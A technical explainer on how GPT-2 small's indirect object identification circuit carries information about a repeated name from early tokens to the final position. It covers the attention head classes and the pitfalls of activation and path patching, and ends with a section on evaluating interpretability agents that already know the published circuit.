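# How information from early context tokens reaches later attention heads in indirect-object circuits

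## The task, the attention head and the route through the circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model has to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. After the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made IOI a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. They traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 language models, arrives at "Mary".

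The vectors GPT-2 computes at a word depend only on that word and the words before it. At the first "Mary" and the first "John", nothing yet marks either name as the one that will recur. Yet at the final "to", twelve tokens after "Mary", the model predicts the right name. The information that determines this prediction must therefore get from the second "John" to the final "to" and affect how the model uses what it stored at the two early names.

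### The prompts and the score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example's 14 tokens are listed below, numbered from zero. The names can appear in either order.

| Position | IO-first prompt | S-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | When | When |
| 1 | Mary (IO) | John (S1) |
| 2 | and | and (S1+1) |
| 3 | John (S1) | Mary (IO) |
| 4 | went (S1+1) | went |
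| 5–8 | to the store , | to the store , |
| 9 | John (S2) | John (S2) |
| 10–12 | gave a drink | gave a drink |
| 13 | to (END) | to (END) |

IO is the indirect object, the name that occurs once. S is the subject of the main clause, which occurs first at S1 and again at S2. S1+1 is the token after S1, labeled because some attention heads move information through it. END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Researchers call the IO-first order ABBA and the S-first order BABA, where A is the indirect object, B is the subject and the fourth letter is the correct answer.

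Swapping the two early names doesn't change the correct answer or the positions of S2 and END. It moves S1 from position 3 to position 1, which increases its distance from S2 from six tokens to eight, and it changes the token at S1+1 from "went" to "and". Many experiments on this circuit use this swap.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in both orders. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All of these are one token long, so every role falls at a predictable position within a template. In two of the templates, the two people have a long argument and afterwards one speaks to the other, instead of giving a gift.

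The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to each entry in its vocabulary before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for the IO name minus the score for the S name:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S}) = \log\frac{P(\text{IO})}{P(\text{S})}$$

A logit difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same probability, and a negative one means that it gives the repeated name the higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked IO above S in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, because many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only Mary and John, so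 anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general increase for all names, cancels out.

A very small model can learn to choose between the two names. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, with six-token sequences and six possible names. A one-layer model with two attention heads reached perfect accuracy, while a one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. GPT-2 small, which learned the task as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, uses a much longer route. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found is therefore specific to one network, and there is no reason to think that the task requires it.

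### The residual stream and the attention head

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. Its internal vectors hold 768 numbers, its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions.

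All these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a given layer receives at position $i$ as an exact sum:

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\text{emb}(t_i)$ is a learned vector for the token, $\text{pos}(i)$ is a learned vector for the position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what the earlier component $c$ added at that position. Each component adds to the stream without overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. This is why a head in layer 9 can still use what the model wrote at "Mary" in layer 0.

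A head begins by reading the stream through layer normalisation, which centres the vector, rescales it to a standard length and applies a learned adjustment. From here on $x_i$ stands for the normalised vector. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices and adds three learned constants, called biases, to get a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q \qquad k_j = x_j W_K + b_K \qquad v_j = x_j W_V + b_V$$

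Each of these holds 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, a twelfth of the width of the stream. To decide how strongly position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides it by the square root of 64:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern:

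$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\, W_O$$

Apart from the biases, this presentation follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Both sums stop at $i$, which expresses the timing problem formally. In every layer, the key and value at "Mary" in the IO-first prompt depend only on "When Mary", and those at the first "John" depend only on "When Mary and John".

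Take head 9.9, one of the heads that supply the answer. At END it forms a query from the stream at "to", compares it with the keys of all 14 positions, and adds a weighted average of their values to the stream at "to". How much more weight it gives to Mary than to the first John follows from the formulas, because the denominator of the softmax is the same for both:

$$\log\frac{A_{\text{END},\text{IO}}}{A_{\text{END},\text{S1}}} = \frac{q_{\text{END}} \cdot (k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}})}{8}$$

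If the right-hand side equals 2, Mary gets about 7.4 times the attention that John gets. Because the expression is a product, the keys of the two early names must differ, and the query at END must point in the right direction along that difference. Only the query can reflect which name the sentence repeats, because END comes after S2 and the two early names come before it.

### Where to read and what to copy

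When a head is written in terms of the residual stream, its four matrices always occur in two fixed pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ determines the attention scores and therefore the attention pattern. The product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ determines what a position contributes to the output once the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They justify studying them separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, ignoring layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV circuits alone account for that function.

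Because keys and values are separate, a head may find an early name by one property and copy a different one. For example, it could select position 1 because of its place in the sentence and copy the information that the token there is "Mary". Evidence about the keys is therefore not evidence about the values, and each needs its own experiments.

The biases complicate the QK side a little. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, multiply out the product of query and key:

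$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_Q b_K^{\top} + b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + b_Q b_K^{\top}$$

The two terms that contain $b_K$ are the same for every source position $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining bias term, $b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$, gives each source position a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the reading position contains. In GPT-2 the bonus is very large for the first token of the text. On 40-token passages of prose, mathematics and code, the heads in layers 3 to 10 placed on average 0.563 of their attention on that first token, measured from the second half of each passage. Because the weights sum to one, when a head places half of its attention on "When", a weight of 0.3 on a name is most of the rest.

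On the output side, the model takes the final stream vector at END, normalises it once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. Because the stream is a sum, so are the logits, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Write $u_{\text{IO}}$ and $u_{\text{S}}$ for the columns that belong to the two names. Up to the scaling by the last normalisation, a component that adds $\Delta_c$ at END contributes directly

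$$\Delta_c(\text{END}) \cdot (u_{\text{IO}} - u_{\text{S}})$$

to the logit difference. A head can thus matter in two ways: by adding to this sum itself, or by changing what later components add.

### How position enters the stream

Nothing in the attention formulas depends on word order, apart from the rule that a head cannot read ahead. A transformer therefore needs some other source of information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the token's embedding at the input, one vector for each of the 1,024 positions:

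$$x_i^{(0)} = \text{emb}(t_i) + p_i$$

The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sine and cosine waves for its position vectors. GPT-2 learned its position vectors in training and seems to have arrived at something similar. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 has learned a wave-like position bias, along with a penalty that grows with distance. Elhage and colleagues point out that when position vectors are made of sines and cosines, moving a fixed number of tokens along the text rotates the vector. This is useful because a QK matrix can contain that rotation, which lets a head attend to "one token back" from anywhere in the text, even though the model receives only absolute positions.

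GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream. The stream feeds the values as well as the queries and keys, so a head can copy information about one token's position to another token. Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys according to position and add nothing to the stream. In those models the values do not receive position from the input in this way, so a relay that carries position would have to get it from another source.

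Later layers may use a transformed version of $p_i$ instead of the raw vector, since the MLP in layer 0 transforms it. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested which version matters for attention to the first token. When they swapped the transformed position signal between the first two positions, attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.035. Swapping the raw position vectors left it at 0.557. This makes it plausible that the heads that read the names also rely on a transformed version of position, but doesn't prove it, because the test covered only attention to the first token.

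### Three ways for one head to affect another

Suppose an earlier head adds a vector $\Delta$ to the stream at some position. A later head reads that position through three matrices, so (again ignoring normalisation) its query there shifts by $\Delta W_Q$, its key by $\Delta W_K$ and its value by $\Delta W_V$. Elhage and colleagues called these effects Q-, K- and V-composition.

- **Query composition** (Q-composition): the earlier head writes at the position from which the later head reads, and so changes which sources match.
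- **Key composition** (K-composition): the earlier head writes at a source position, and so changes how well that source matches a query from elsewhere.
- **Value composition** (V-composition): the earlier head again writes at a source position, but the change affects what the later head carries away from there.

Query and key composition alter the attention pattern, whereas value composition chains two movements of information without altering it. If one head copies something from position 3 to position 9, and a later head copies it from position 9 to position 13, the pair behaves like a single head that copies from position 3 to position 13. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

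A head that writes at END can change the name movers' queries but not their keys or values at "Mary". Changing those would require writing at "Mary", where no head has access to later tokens.

### The head classes

The circuit of Wang and colleagues uses all three kinds of composition in sequence. In the IO-first prompt, previous token heads at "went" (S1+1) copy information about the preceding token, "John". At the second "John" (S2), induction heads match the current token against that copied information (key composition) and so attend to "went". Duplicate token heads, also at S2, attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write to the residual stream at S2 that this name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads copy this information from S2 to END (value composition). Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads (query composition) and steers them away from S1,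 using both the name's identity (the token signal) and its location (the position signal). The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

In the S-first prompt the same steps run through "and" instead of "went".

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits, mainly by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt along one chosen route. Their preprint lists 26 heads in seven classes. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the work, gives 28 heads in the same number of classes. The table follows the preprint, which lists every head by class. The circuit does not include the MLPs, but they do affect the model's output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP after layer 0 with an average, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. They left the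 reason to future work.

A head always writes at the position that supplied its query, so "writes at" in the table also indicates where the head is active.

| Class | Heads | Reads from | Writes at | Proposed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1 | S1+1 | Which token came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S1 | S2 | That S has occurred before, and where |
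| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S1+1 | S2 | That S has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 | END | A signal that turns the name movers' queries away from S1 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The names, mostly IO | END | The name it attends to, raising its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The names, mostly IO | END | The name it attends to, lowering its logit |
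| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head | END | Usually the name it attends to; these heads matter mainly when the name movers are switched off |

Some of these heads fit their classes only loosely. Wang and colleagues call 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because they also attend to other tokens. The backup heads behave differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both early names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers the score of the name there.

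## Ways to test what a key or value carries

The claim that the key at "Mary" carries the token's position could mean three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The position is decodable: the key's numbers are enough to work it out. A trained classifier can show this.
2. The position affects the output through the key. To show this, researchers have to change the key and rerun the model.
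3. A particular later head reads the position from the key. Here the change has to reach that head and no other.

The attention formula shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. If position adds a component $\delta$ to the key at "Mary" in head 9.9, the attention score shifts by $q_{\text{END}} \cdot \delta / 8$. This shift is zero if the query at END is perpendicular to $\delta$, even when a classifier can easily find $\delta$. If the key at the first "John" contains the same component, both names' scores shift equally and the difference between them doesn't change.

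Results also depend on which vector a researcher examines. A key has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so $W_K$ discards at least 704 of them. A property that is decodable from the stream at "Mary" may be missing from head 9.9's key there but present in its value, or vice versa.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded vectors. To test for position, researchers would run many prompts, record the keys at the two early names, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot k + b$ predicts which position each key came from. High accuracy on new prompts means that the keys contain position, or something correlated with it in those prompts. In the example template, position 1 always follows "When" and position 3 always follows "and", so the probe might be using the preceding word. Training only on IO-first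 prompts is a worse mistake. The probe could then label the early names "IO" and "S1" perfectly by distinguishing position 1 from position 3, although neither key can depend on the later repetition. With random names and an equal mix of both orders, its accuracy would fall to chance.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each recorded vector as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses this definition for the IOI task, with weights that cannot be negative:

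$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad f_j(x) \ge 0$$

A training penalty keeps most of the weights $f_j$ at zero, in the hope that each direction $d_j$ will stand for something a person can name. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the layer-9 stream at END, using 2,000 IOI prompts. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature had a mean activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it was the subject. This correlation shows only that the role is decodable at END, though much of the literature would label such a feature "this name is the indirect object". The dictionary can also summarize the vector poorly. In the IOI experiments of *SAGE* (2024), a supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and sparse autoencoders with 32,000 and 128,000 dimensions fell short of it.

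### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic test of whether a model uses a vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a counterfactual ("corrupted") prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one chosen vector with its saved clean version. Everything downstream of that vector recomputes.

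They express the result as the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

All three terms use the two names of the clean prompt. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

Researchers can overwrite a whole residual stream vector, a head's output, or a single key or value. Overwriting only the key at "Mary" in head 9.9 tests where the head attends, and overwriting only the value tests what it copies. The logit difference is a rather indirect measure for keys, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest that researchers can also measure something internal, such as a name mover's attention to IO.

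The choice of counterfactual can determine which heads a test detects. Zhang and Nanda first replaced the name at S2 with the IO name, then restored the output of one head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference as the measure, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two early names instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers.

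Zhang and Nanda also tried corrupting S2 with random noise instead of replacing it with another name. On clean prompts, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on IO. With noise, they placed 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1, and head 0.10, a duplicate token head that normally helps, appeared harmful. With a real name at S2, the name movers attended as usual, but with the roles of the two names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar words whenever the tokens align.

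### Mean ablation and three-name prompts

The crudest way to switch off a head is to set its output to zero. But later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead used mean ablation, replacing the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant.

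Wang and colleagues' reference set, p_ABC, uses the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name recurs, so there is no single right answer. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name recurs, because one does in every such prompt. They averaged activations separately for each template and position, since the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

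Mean ablation over p_ABC prompts also preserves position information. Within a template, position 1 has the same position vector in every prompt, so the average still contains it. Mean-ablating the heads that write at "Mary" removes the information they write about that particular name but keeps what they write about its position, so a small effect would not be evidence that position doesn't matter.

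*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favours overwriting an activation with one from a single real prompt, arguing that zeros and averages are both too far from anything the model produces.

### Path patching

Overwriting the output of head 7.9 at END alters the stream that every later component receives, so a drop in the logit difference wouldn't show whether head 9.9 read the change directly. Path patching restricts the change to one route, from a sender head to a receiver, which can be a query, a key, a value or the final stream vector. Wang and colleagues' algorithm takes four passes through the model, shown here for the route from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9, with the Mary-and-John sentence as the original and the Alice-Bob-Carol sentence as the counterfactual.

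- **Pass A.** Run the counterfactual and save the output of 7.9 at END. No name has recurred, so this output contains no information about a repeated name.
- **Pass B.** Run the original and save the output of every head.
- **Pass C.** Run the original again with the output of 7.9 from pass A and every other head frozen at its output from pass B. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Save the query that 9.9 forms at END from this altered stream.
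- **Pass D.** Run the original once more and overwrite only that query with the saved one. Let everything else recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

Without the freezing in pass C, head 7.9 could affect 9.9 indirectly through head 8.6, which is in the next layer and also writes at END. The MLPs in layers 7 and 8 are not frozen, so "direct" here means "through no other attention head", and an MLP may still have transformed the signal.

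The effect on attention follows from the formulas. Ignoring the MLPs and layer normalisation, the saved query is

$$q' = q + \left(h^{\text{new}}_{7.9} - h^{\text{orig}}_{7.9}\right) W_Q$$

and because the keys at the early names are untouched, the logarithm of the attention ratio between Mary and the first John changes by

$$\frac{(q' - q) \cdot (k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}})}{8}$$

If the patch lowers this logarithm from 2 to 1, for example, the ratio drops from about 7.4 to about 2.7. The change in pass D also affects the name movers in layer 10, the negative name movers and the backup heads, so the measured logit difference includes those effects. Wang and colleagues averaged this difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

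This test supports the third claim. It also shows whether head A affects the output only through head B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching does not distinguish these two cases.

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the name movers' queries, to the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads, and to the queries and keys of the induction heads. They did not apply it to the name movers' keys and values at the early names. They reasoned that those keys probably contain little task-specific information, because the names come so early, and that the values appear to copy the token.

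### What a counterfactual changes

A patch transfers only the differences between two prompts, so overwriting a vector that is the same in both runs has no effect, however important the vector is. For example, changing S2 from "John" to "Mary" leaves the keys and values at the early names unchanged, because the architecture doesn't let a token affect earlier positions. Patching those keys and values therefore has exactly zero effect, whether or not the model uses the early names.

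The table compares seven counterfactuals with the original prompt, in which the repeated name, John, comes second and its two mentions are six tokens apart.

| Change to the prompt | Names in order | Identity of the repeated name | Order (repeated name first or second) | Repetition | Distance between mentions | Keys and values at the early names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the early names | John, Mary, John | Same | Changed | Same | 6 → 8 | Changed |
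| Put the IO name at S2 | Mary, John, Mary | Changed | Changed | Same | 6 → 8 | Same |
| New names in the same roles | Alice, Bob, Bob | Changed | Same | Same | Same | Changed |
| Three unrelated names (p_ABC) | Alice, Bob, Carol | None repeated | None repeated | Removed | None | Changed |
| Unrelated name at S2 only | Mary, John, Alice | None repeated | None repeated | Removed | None | Same |
| Extra words at the start | Mary, John, John | Same | Same | Same | Same | Changed |
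| Extra words after the early names | Mary, John, John | Same | Same | Same | Longer | Same |

None of these prompt changes isolates every property. Swapping the early names changes both order and distance, so that swap alone can't separate their effects. The three-name prompts change the names and also remove the repetition, so they are useful for finding relevant heads but not for determining what those heads transmit. At the early names, though, p_ABC changes only the names. Patching head 9.9's key at "Mary" from p_ABC therefore tests whether the name's identity matters there, not whether its position does. To separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, Wang and colleagues built six more datasets that combine such changes.

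Distance is the hardest property to vary on its own, because adding words changes the number of tokens, so position 9 in one prompt no longer corresponds to position 9 in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, excluded such changes from its patching analyses for this reason. In IOI prompts, a researcher can avoid the problem by matching vectors by role, copying from S2 to S2 or from END to END.

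### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

Wang and colleagues used path patching to put counterfactual vectors into a clean run, whereas Zhang and Nanda put clean vectors into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising, which shows whether a vector was necessary for the behaviour, and the second denoising, which shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, offers the two as separate modes.

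To raise "Mary", head 9.9 needs a query that favours Mary's position and a value at that position that contains "Mary". Corrupting either one in the clean run should reduce the head's contribution. In the three-name run, restoring only the query should make the head attend to position 1 and copy "Alice". Restoring only the value makes "Mary" available at position 1, but nothing directs the head there. Both vectors are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone, so using only denoising, one vector at a time, would miss both. Restoring the output of 9.9 would bring "Mary" back, but that output already contains the result of all the earlier steps, so this would reveal little about where the information came from.

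Noising alone can understate a head's importance because backup heads may compensate for its loss. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The choice of measure can also cause a test to miss heads. Zhang and Nanda found that the original IO name has a probability of about 0.0005 in three-name prompts. Restoring a negative name mover can't visibly lower a probability this close to zero, so they detected neither of the two negative name movers when they measured probability, but they could detect them with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a weakness of logit difference. A corrupted run tends to favour the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like an improvement. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately.

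### When a successful patch misleads

A patched model is in a state that no prompt produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push internal vectors away from those that occur naturally. Sometimes this is harmless, because later components ignore the difference. In the cases that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes as pernicious, the patch gives the expected output through a pathway that the model never uses on real text. The output looks the same in the harmless and pernicious cases. Replacing a head's whole output with one from a real prompt is less risky than replacing a single direction within a vector, although the combination with the rest of the residual stream may still be new.

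*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two controls. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The other takes its vectors from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, so any effect that survives has to come from content that doesn't depend on the tokens. For IOI, the equivalent of the second control is a prompt with new names in the same roles. If S-inhibition output from "Alice and Bob … Bob" still steers the name movers towards "Mary", the names can't be causing the effect.

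A further assumption is that effects measured one at a time can be added up. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on pairs of S-inhibition and name mover heads. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head's output is forced to $u$ and the name mover's to $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. They measured

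$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$T$ is zero if replacing the name mover's output has the same effect whatever the S-inhibition head writes. Patching one head at a time generally gives neither $Y(u,v)$ nor $Y(u,0)$, because the name mover recomputes its output when only the S-inhibition head changes. In the median run, the typical size of $T$ was 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest single value in a run was typically around 17% of that effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all eight templates. The planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most control values were too close to numerical noise.

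So the two outputs combine almost additively in the logit difference. But the experiment holds the name mover's output fixed, so it excludes the circuit's main route, which changes that output through the name mover's query. Kadu and colleagues state that they did not test this route.

### Agents that already know the circuit

Software can now do much of the work of locating a circuit, but explaining what its parts do still largely requires people, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Several groups are trying to have language models do this step, and IOI is an obvious test case because its heads and their roles have been published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could run patching experiments and inspect attention patterns.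 They gave it the heads of six published circuits, including IOI, and found that its descriptions compared fairly well with the published ones.

When asked about the IOI circuit without any experiments or web access, Claude correctly listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous token heads and induction heads. Its only error in these lists was adding 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, described the circuit less accurately. It named 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and left out three of the real ones. It also described these heads as lowering the subject's logit directly, whereas in the published account they work mainly through the name movers' queries.

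The agent never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terminology. One of its final reports concluded that head 9.9 encodes structure and not the identity of the name, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the head as copying the name.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing randomly shuffled results with the real ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. The experiments therefore mattered, but below that level the agent could have stayed accurate either by relying on memory or by filtering out the noise.

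An agent that reproduces the IOI circuit has therefore not shown that it can discover one. Patching results on GPT-2 small are unaffected, since the model is older than the published circuit. A fairer test of an agent would use prompts with no published results, or a measure that needs no published answer. Haklay and colleagues propose one such measure, which swaps the weights of two heads and treats the change in the model's predictions as the distance between them. Heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits these distances, the published IOI classes scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28.

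## How news of the repeated name travels from its first mention to the end

The model computes the vectors at S1 without access to the later repetition, so a head at END can't get information about the repetition from S1 alone.

A single head at END couldn't detect the repetition by reading both mentions either, because each attention score compares the reading position with only one source position. A head at "to" can compare "to" with each "John", but not the two "Johns" with each other. That comparison has to happen at S2, where the query comes from the second "John" and one of the keys comes from the first. The information therefore has to make two hops, from S1 to S2 (position 9) and from S2 to END (position 13). GPT-2 small has two routes for the first hop.

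### Matching the name directly

The direct route uses the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0. At S2 their queries match their keys at S1, because both come from the same word, and the heads copy their values at S1 into the residual stream at S2. Head 0.1 is in the first layer, where the stream contains only the token embedding and the position vector, so it doesn't depend on any earlier head.

Wang and colleagues checked that these heads respond to repetition in general and not only to names in their templates. They drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence, so that each token in the second half had a copy 100 positions back. They measured how much attention each head placed on that copy. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three highest scorers in the model.

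Head 0.10, the third member of the class, did not stand out on this test. In ordinary web text it attends strongly to the current token, and it attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name, so it may be a duplicate token head only for names. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the scores and replaced 0.10 with head 0.5, which scored highest of all.

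### Matching the name through the next word

The other route takes two steps. First, the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about "John" into the residual stream at S1+1, which is "went" in the IO-first prompt. The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 then compute keys at S1+1 that contain this information, and their queries at the second "John" match those keys.

This step is key composition. Wang and colleagues tested it by path patching each earlier head into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 and found two main heads that supported the correct answer, 4.11 and 2.2. Patching into the induction heads' queries at S2 had no significant effect. This counts against a variant of the mechanism that other researchers had described in GPT-2, in which the earlier head changes the query.

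Tests on random sequences also supported these roles. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 attended most to the preceding token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and among the 20 that most raised that token's logit.

That last result is typical of an induction head, which predicts "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI sentence this would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help with the final word. The circuit instead uses the same output at S2 as information about where the name appeared before. Wang and colleagues noted that they had not investigated how this works.

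### How an attention pattern becomes content

Later heads can read what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream, but not its attention pattern. What the head writes depends on where it attended, so its output can carry information about that position.

Suppose that at S2 head 3.0 places nearly all its attention on S1. Its output is then roughly

$$h_{\text{S2}} \approx A_{\text{S2},\text{S1}}\; v_{\text{S1}}\, W_O$$

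The value $v_{\text{S1}}$ comes from a stream that contains the embedding of "John" and the position vector of S1. This vector is $p_3$ in the IO-first prompt and $p_1$ in the S-first prompt. If the attention weight stays the same, and ignoring layer normalisation and anything that earlier components wrote at S1, swapping the early names changes the output by

$$A_{\text{S2},\text{S1}}\,(p_3 - p_1)\, W_V W_O$$

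Only the location of the match has changed, since the head's weights and the repeated name are the same, and that difference is now part of the vector at S2. But the difference would be zero if $W_V W_O$ discarded the position vectors. Wang and colleagues reported that they had not had time to check whether the duplicate token heads' output matrices copy position embeddings.

The induction heads could also convey the location through the word at S1+1, the position they read from. In all 15 templates, that word is "and" if the repeated name comes first and some other word if it comes second. An induction head could therefore convey the order of the names by copying only the word's identity, without a position vector.

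The same reasoning explains how a head can signal that a token is repeated. Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that heads tend to attend to the first token of the text when nothing matches. A duplicate token head's output therefore depends on whether it finds an earlier copy.

### From S2 to END

The S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 carry the information over the second hop, from S2 to END. On IOI prompts, their attention from END to S2 averages 0.51. Their output depends on where S1 is, although they attend mainly to other tokens. Swapping the early names changes neither the token at S2 nor its position, so the information about S1 in their output must come from what earlier heads wrote at S2.

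Wang and colleagues tested whether that information enters through the values or the keys at S2. They path-patched earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' values, keys and queries separately, taking the replacement outputs from three-name prompts.

| Input to the S-inhibition heads | Formed at | Earlier heads with a clear direct effect | Normal effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
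| Values | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Raise it |
| Keys | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Raise it |
| Keys | S2 | 0.1, 3.0 | Lower it |
| Queries | END | None | – |

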